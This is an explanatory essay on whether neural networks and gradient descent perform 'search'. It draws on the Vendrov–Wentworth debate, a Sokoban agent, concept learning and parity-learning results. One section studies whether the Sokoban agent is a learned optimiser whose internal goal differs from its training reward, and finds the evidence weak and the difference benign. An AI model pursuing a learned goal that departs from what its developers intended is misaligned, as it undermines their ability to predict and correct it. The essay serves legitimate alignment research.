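Vendrov did not accept the argument from compactness. In Wentworth's version, a method that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the others free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it. Suppose a network has ten parameters with ten possible values each. A method that fixes three of them leaves $10^7$ possible settings, while one that fixes six leaves $10^4$. A random setting is then 1,000 times as likely to implement the first method.

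Vendrov answers that training favours small parameters rather than short descriptions. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared parameters. If 100 units carry the same signal, one weight of 10 and 100 weights of 0.1 produce the same output. The sum of squares is 100 for the single weight but only 1 for the 100 small weights, so weight decay favours the small weights. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said he had mathematical results hinting that preferring small parameters might be roughly equivalent to preferring short descriptions. Vendrov replied that his position would depend on whether this was true.

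The results in *ALPINE* also count against the idea that gradient descent generally prefers compact solutions. For a large graph, a table of roads plus a search procedure would be shorter than a table of roads plus a table of reachability. Yet even six-layer networks often failed to find routes that a search over the known roads would have found. Their training examples didn't require those routes, so this is evidence only about training on tasks that don't require search.

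### A million sequences or a thousand updates

The memory and computation a search needs depend heavily on the kind of search. Suppose a single piece on a board of 100 squares can move in four directions, and the goal is ten moves away. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences of ten moves. Vendrov's imaginary network can't hold them all at once, because its 100 kilobytes are only 800,000 bits, less than one bit per sequence. It also can't go through them one after another, because it has only 50 steps.

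The network could instead spread a signal from the goal. It marks the goal's square, then every square next to a marked one, and so on. Walls block the signal. Each step updates 100 squares, so ten steps take 1,000 updates, which is well within the budget. The mover then goes to whichever neighbouring square was marked first.

Spreading the signal takes about a thousandth as many operations because many sequences lead to the same square. Going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right, and the best way to continue from there is the same. The million sequences end on at most 100 different squares.

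This comparison is different for Sokoban, where the player's moves also change the positions of the boxes. Two sequences can bring the player to the same square but leave the boxes in different places. On an 8 by 8 board without inner walls, four boxes and a player have about 38 million possible arrangements. Updating all of them ten times would take about 380 million updates, while there are only about a million sequences of ten moves to list. For 20 moves, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences but only 760 million updates, so updating again requires less computation. However, storing even one bit per arrangement would take almost five megabytes of memory.

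Taufeeque and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently as boards get larger. Their agent grows a route for each box across the squares, much as if it were the only thing moving, and handles some conflicts between boxes separately, rather than keeping track of every arrangement. This resembles Wentworth's relaxed problems.

Vendrov is therefore right that a network can't practically list many complete plans, but this isn't a good argument against search in general. The graph networks that learned path merging also searched without listing complete plans.

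We can't tell from the Sokoban agent which methods gradient descent favours, because the agent had almost every advantage that either side mentions. It trained on 900,000 different levels, and it can continue a computation from one move to the next. It also uses the same small kernels on every square, which keeps its description short. The levels have much in common with the randomised mazes that Vendrov named as an exception. We would need to vary these conditions one at a time to find out which matter.

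### Is the Sokoban agent a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues present their agent as an answer to the question of whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and claim that it has a learned value function that differs from its training reward.

They base the second claim on the strength of the activations along each route. They compare this strength to a Q function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. But the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a Q function would give longer routes lower values. In the test with two partial routes, the agent would lose 1.3 points over the 13 pushes of the longer route and 0.7 points over the seven pushes of the shorter one, not counting any steps between pushes. The activations don't include this penalty, and the agent chose the longer route.

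This shows that the agent doesn't compare routes by adding up their costs, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has a different goal. Breadth-first search doesn't need to compare the costs of complete routes either, and it still finds the shortest one because of the order in which it examines places. The agent extends all its routes at about the same speed, so it usually finds the shortest one too. The researchers got it to prefer the longer route only by writing partial routes into its activations. The evidence for a different goal would be more convincing if the agent regularly took longer routes on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference as benign.

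Other parts of the network may also contain information about length. The agent has a separate output that predicts its future reward, and the researchers think this output probably counts the squares on the planned routes.

Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly we read it. The agent searches through possible routes, and some of its channels represent the targets. But the definition also requires an explicit objective that scores the candidates, and the strength of a route's activations is at best a rough version of such an objective.

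Even if the agent qualifies, its goals are very narrow. The project grew out of earlier work on a maze network, which *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes. That network fills in the maze starting from the dead ends. It makes a junction negative if all the filled paths there are negative, and positive if any is positive. The write-up calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that such a limited range of goals makes the network less useful for studying more capable optimisers.

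The Sokoban agent can handle new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but we can't give it any task except putting boxes on targets. *Pacing outside the box*, a post by researchers at FAR AI, the organisation behind this work, presents the agent as a learned optimiser for others to study. The post also says it isn't clear that the agent will behave as a utility maximiser, a system that consistently chooses whatever scores highest on some measure. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would give a system coherent goals, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

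### Is "search" specific enough to look for?

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov means a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. By that definition, a person who solves a problem after considering a few dozen options is hardly searching. Wentworth would call that person's reasoning a clear case of search.

Several commenters found Wentworth's definition too broad. It seems to include formulas that solve some systems of equations directly, without considering any alternatives. Wentworth replied that methods that work for only a few kinds of problem don't count. Hubinger told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define".

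NicholasKees and janus show why it doesn't help to define search as any process that narrows down possibilities. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible images to a single label, layer by layer, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimisation that worries people. They also point out that nobody knows what form a goal would take inside a learned search. In A*, the goal is a place on the map, while in Monte Carlo tree search it is a function that evaluates positions. A network that breaks problems into smaller ones might have many temporary goals, none of which looks like the overall one.

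A broader definition makes the problem worse. It has to allow for one candidate or many if it is to include A*, gradient descent and binary search, which discards half of the remaining options at each step, and the candidates could be actions, outcomes or points in between. Almost any series of steps that ends in a choice would then qualify, so researchers couldn't use the definition to tell networks apart. A narrow definition is easier to test, but a negative result doesn't rule out other kinds of search.

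Because a network has a limited number of layers, it may only approximate a search with a series of rules of thumb, which need not serve one consistent goal. Researchers who hope to find a network's goal by first finding its search could therefore find the search but no goal.

It may be more practical to look for the parts of a search, such as generating, scoring and eliminating options. These are easier to define, and researchers can check when each one appears during training. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend routes, negative values that erase them and connections through which routes compete. Those findings don't depend on whether the agent counts as searching.

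## Is learning itself a kind of search?

The word "search" causes similar trouble when applied to training. Hubinger and colleagues called gradient descent a search through parameter settings, but NicholasKees and janus noted that not everyone would accept this. In this section, "search" refers to the training procedure unless otherwise stated.

### Looking through hypotheses

Mitchell (1979), in *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem*, treated learning a concept from examples as a search problem. He sorted existing learning programs by their search strategies, then compared the strategies' capabilities and computational costs. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates the idea with a friend called Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport only on some days:

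| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoys it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For each attribute, a hypothesis either requires a particular value or accepts any value. The sky has three possible values and the other attributes have two each, which gives 973 different hypotheses, including the one that Aldo never enjoys the sport.

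A method called Find-S starts with the most specific hypothesis and loosens it only when a good day doesn't fit. After day 1, the hypothesis requires all six values from that day. Day 2 removes the humidity requirement, and day 4 removes the ones for water and forecast. Find-S goes through only four of the 973 hypotheses and ends with "sunny, warm air, strong wind".

Six hypotheses fit all four days. Another method, candidate elimination, keeps track of all six by storing only the most specific one and the two most general ones ("sunny" and "warm air"), because every hypothesis between them also fits. Both methods search the whole space in Mitchell's sense without listing every hypothesis in it.

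The choice of representation limits what either method can learn. There are 96 possible kinds of day and therefore $2^{96}$ ways to divide them into good and bad ones, but the learner can represent only 973 of those ways. If Aldo likes sunny and cloudy days but not rainy ones, none of the 973 is right.

### Gradient descent in the same terms

For a neural network, the search space is every possible setting of the weights. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16,000,000}$ settings. The architecture determines which functions these settings can represent, and the error measures how well each function fits the data. The slope of the error replaces the ordering from specific to general, because the learner can use it to choose a direction without listing the alternatives.

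But gradient descent calculates how to change each weight instead of trying different settings and comparing the results. Suppose the network from the first section has one weight of 2, an input of 3 and a right answer of 9. A program that compares settings could try weights of 1.9 and 2.1, find squared errors of 10.89 and 7.29, and keep 2.1. Gradient descent computes the slope of the error at the current weight, −18, and raises the weight because the slope is negative. With a million weights, trying each one in both directions would take two million forward passes per step. Computing all the slopes together takes about as much computation as a few forward passes.

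Gradient descent is a search in the broad sense of moving through a space of candidates towards a better one. Plain gradient descent doesn't meet a stricter definition that requires generating several candidates and choosing between them, because it holds one parameter setting at a time and never goes back to an earlier one.

Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, go further and derive training methods as solutions to a navigation problem. The learner's position is its parameter setting, and the height of the landscape is the error. Under their assumptions, gradient descent is the best method for a learner that optimises over a short horizon. Planning over a longer horizon leads to momentum, a common variant that adds part of the previous step to the current one:

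$$v \leftarrow \beta v - \eta \nabla L(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v$$

Here $v$ is the step and $\beta$ is the share of the previous step that carries over. This derivation explains why momentum might work well, but it doesn't make momentum a planner, because the formula uses past and present slopes and represents no future steps.

### Search and learning as two methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He names search and learning as the only two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way". The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning. Success in Go came about 20 years later from combining search with a value function learned through self-play.

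Sutton says learning is "like search", but only in that both can use massive amounts of computation. In these games, a search examines the consequences of moves from the current position, and the program can discard the results once it has moved. Learning instead changes the parameters, so it affects every later game. Leela's training connects the two by teaching its policy to match search results.

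At the end of the essay, Sutton uses "search" more broadly. He wants AI systems to contain methods that find good approximations to a complex world, and writes that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". Learning is one of those methods, so in this sense it is a way of searching. The essay's argument is about which methods benefit from more computation, and it doesn't depend on which meaning of "search" is used.

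### Building a program piece by piece

Many researchers who study the insides of networks hold a more specific version of the search view. They think deep learning works because it finds simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a procedure built from small, reusable parts. They contrast this with the view that a network merely fits a curve using weights that have no particular meaning.

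One of their main examples is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It first memorised the training pairs and failed on all others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. By then it had developed a method that nobody had given it, in which each number is an angle on a circle, so that 100 is 100/113 of a full turn. Adding the angles for 100 and 50 gives one full turn plus 37/113 of a turn, which is the same position on the circle as 37. The network uses several such circles at once.

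On this view, gradient descent is more like building a program than searching through a list of programs. It changes existing parts a little at a time, and a half-built part can already reduce the error.

One objection is that the name supporters use, "program synthesis", is a poor way to distinguish construction from enumeration, because it already names an established field whose students first learn to list every program in order. Another objection is that the claim is unsurprising, because it is hard to see what networks would learn other than fairly simple solutions made of reusable parts. The same critic expects these solutions to resemble evolved organisms, modular in many ways but with many odd connections between the parts, and simple but not the simplest possible.

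Supporters reply that many people in machine learning still don't see networks this way. They also concede two larger gaps. First, nobody has a good definition of a program in a space of continuous weights. If we slowly change the weights of the memorising network into those of the network that adds angles, its behaviour changes smoothly, and no particular point marks the switch from one program to the other. Second, nobody can explain in general how gradient descent would find simple programs with so little computation when enumeration needs so much.

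The critic also suggests that a network holds many partial solutions at once, and that training strengthens some and weakens others. The addition network is some evidence for this, because the angle method formed before the memorised answers disappeared. If this is common, gradient descent does in a sense compare alternatives, but they are parts of one network rather than separate settings of its weights.

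### A rule hidden in ten of twenty bits

Learning a parity rule shows how these methods differ. Each input has 20 bits, and the label is "odd" if an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and knows that ten bits matter, but not which ten.

Enumeration is easy here. There are $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways to choose ten bits. Any two different rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules that remain. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1 in 5,000. A program can test the rules one at a time and drop each at its first mistake, which takes an average of two examples per wrong rule.

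Learning this rule is much harder with gradient descent. If we write every 1 as −1 and every 0 as +1, the label becomes the product of the ten hidden bits. Different rules of this kind are uncorrelated. For example, the product of the rules $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ is $x_2x_3$, because $x_1^2 = 1$, and this averages to zero over random inputs. The same is true of long rules, so a rule with nine of the ten bits right is no more accurate than a coin flip, and a learner that has found nine of them gets no sign that it is close.

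Suppose the network outputs $f(x)$, the label is $y(x)$, and $g(x)$ is the slope of the output with respect to one weight. For half the squared error, the slope of the average error is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[y(x)\,g(x)]$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden rule, and it measures how strongly $g$ correlates with that rule. Because the rules are uncorrelated with each other, no $g$ can correlate strongly with many of them. If $\chi_S$ is the rule for the set of bits $S$, then

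$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$$

If the right-hand side is 1, the average squared correlation over all 184,756 rules is at most 1/184,756, so a typical correlation is no larger than about 0.0023. A batch of 100 examples estimates the slope with a random error of about 0.1, which is 43 times that bound. Training will still change the weights, but the direction of the change will hardly depend on the rule. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves more generally that the gradient's sensitivity to the target falls in proportion to the number of uncorrelated functions the target could be.

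This argument is about the average rule, so particular rules could still be easy to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with added noise, fail to learn any fixed parity rule above a minimal size.

Rules with few hidden bits are learnable. With three hidden bits out of 20, there are only 1,140 rules, and the bound on a typical correlation rises to about 0.03. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of network learn such rules, usually with a sudden jump in accuracy. On small problems, the number of steps before the jump grows roughly as $n^{O(k)}$ for $k$ hidden bits out of $n$. The number of candidate rules grows similarly, which suggests that training might search at random until it finds the right bits.

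Barak and colleagues' analysis rules out that training is a blind search. The gradient steadily strengthens the right solution from early on, but the error and accuracy don't show this progress until they change abruptly. So training can take about as much computation as a blind search even when it isn't one.

The hardness results have an exception. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), gradient descent can learn parity rules in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the researchers construct the starting weights carefully, without knowing the rule. The gradients on individual inputs can contain enough information to reconstruct the rule, even though their average contains almost none. The hardness results therefore apply to ordinary networks and training, not to every method that could be built from gradient steps.

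### Solving it with equations

Linear algebra solves the problem without listing rules or following slopes. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in which sums wrap around at 2. With three bits, the inputs 110, 011 and 010 and the labels odd, odd and even give

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_2 = 0$$

so bits 1 and 3 matter. With 20 bits, 20 independent equations are enough, and a computer solves them in a few thousand operations. It doesn't even need to know that ten bits matter.

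Whether this is a search again depends on the definition. Each independent equation halves the set of possible rules, and the equations describe the remaining set without listing it, as candidate elimination does for Aldo's days. This fits easily within Mitchell's view of search, but someone who expects a search to try out possible rules will see only a calculation.

The method needs correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, some of the equations are false, and solving them together gives a wrong answer or none. Enumeration still works if it has more examples, because the right rule agrees with about 90% of the labels and every wrong rule with about 50%.

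### Gradient training against program search

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient training with a search over short computer programs. Listing programs in order of length needs few examples but far too much computation. With a standard set of 128 characters, there are about $10^{21}$ ten-character strings to check. If a ten-character program fits the rule exactly, the paper's formula gives about 570 examples as enough to pick a program with an error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence.

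To avoid the long list, they used a language model, GPT-5-Thinking, to suggest programs. It received 100 labelled examples and wrote up to five Python programs. A separate procedure ran them on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and the scores of earlier programs didn't influence later ones. For the comparison, the researchers trained three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters from scratch on each task. The table gives the percentage of new inputs classified correctly, with the best of the three models in each case:

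| Task | Gradient training, length 20 | Gradient training, length 100 | Program search, length 20 | Program search, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 50.6 | 50.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Contains 10101010 | 97.5 | 55.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly nested brackets | 65.7 | 51.8 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Prime number | 59.9 | 58.8 | 100 | 100 |

Gradient training still failed on the parity task when given more data. A network with 75 million parameters fitted 100,000 examples perfectly but was near chance on new inputs. Program search scored only 50.1% when the label came from SHA-256, a function designed to look random.

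The paper also proves a lower bound for a version of gradient descent that sees each example's slope with only $b$ bits of precision. To learn the parity rule reliably, this version needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}/2^b$ examples, where $N$ is the number of rules. The bound doesn't explain the failure on 20 bits, where $N$ is 184,756 and its square root is about 430, far below 100,000. For 100 bits, $N$ is about 17 trillion and its square root is about 4 million, so the bound can explain that failure only if $b$ is small.

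Gradient descent trained GPT-5, so the comparison also isn't between learning and search. A set of five blind guesses would include the right parity rule about once in 37,000 attempts, so the model must have narrowed the possibilities greatly before it wrote its programs. In a record of its reasoning on prime numbers, for example, it tried rules about the digits, rejected them after checking their accuracy, moved on to remainders and ended with a standard primality test. The experiment therefore shows that a broadly trained network can guide a search well, even on problems that similar training can't solve from scratch. On five ordinary datasets, such as income and medical records, program search did about as well as standard methods and was the best on only one.

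### Separating the two

In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) tried to assign search and learning to different stages of training. Their paper shows how easily the word "search" changes meaning. It opens by calling training "fundamentally a search process" and later says that parameter space "only supports learning through gradient descent, not search". In the later passage, "search" means making progress by trying random changes, which is impractical with so many parameters.

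The researchers therefore searched over activations. For each training image, they ran an evolutionary search on an untrained network with three blocks of layers. The search kept 240 versions of a block's activations, selected the 20 that led to the best classification, and made 220 new versions by mixing these and adding noise. It produced more than 110,000 candidates per image over all the blocks and the final output. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce the best activations.

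On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this network classified 88.3% of new images correctly, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it classified 61.6% correctly, compared with 62.3%. When shifted and mirrored copies of the images were added to the training data for both methods, the gap on CIFAR-100 grew to 2.6 points for the better of two search-based versions. More searching improved the results up to a point. The search-based networks' activations were very different from those of ordinary networks.

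The experiment shows that an explicit search can supply useful targets for gradient descent, but not that searching finds better solutions, which was the reason for trying it. The search also had an easier task than learning does, because it worked on one image at a time and was given the right answer. Gradient descent still had to find a rule that covers several images. Because only the best result for each image was stored, most of the variety that the search produced never reached the network.

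### What can be tested

Much of the dispute is about what "search" means. Mitchell's definition includes every method in this section, while a definition that requires separate candidates excludes gradient descent and linear algebra. Choosing between these definitions doesn't change any prediction about what a method will learn, but the answers to three narrower questions do.

**Does the method compare alternatives?** A single run of gradient descent follows one path, so its result can depend on where it starts. When Saparov and colleagues trained the same design from 14 random starts, some of the networks learned to search graphs and others got stuck. Training all 14 and keeping the best is a search that uses gradient descent as one of its steps, and it succeeds if any run does. It would probably not help on the parity rule, since the correlations are equally tiny in every run.

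**What feedback guides the next step?** Enumeration only needs feedback on whether a rule fits, while gradient descent needs partly right solutions to have a lower error than wrong ones. The same parity rule should therefore become much easier to learn if we also train the network to write the running total after each hidden bit. The first total is one of the 20 bits, so its correlation with that bit is 1 instead of 0.0023. Each later total adds one more bit to a total the network has already written. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a result of this kind, in which training on written steps made a hard task learnable.

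Gradient descent and enumeration fail on different problems, so the difference between them matters even if we call both of them search. Parity is hard for gradient descent but easy for enumeration. Enumeration fails at recognising photographs because even a small image classifier has too many possible parameter settings to list, while gradient descent routinely finds a good one.

None of these answers determines whether the trained network searches when it runs. Enumerating 184,756 parity rules is a search, but the rule it returns only multiplies ten bits together. An explicit search over route-finding programs could return a stored table or a breadth-first search, depending on which programs it considers and how it scores them. Gradient descent has produced both kinds of result without comparing separate candidates. It produced the stored tables in *ALPINE* and the Sokoban agent, which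 extends several routes and drops the ones that fail.
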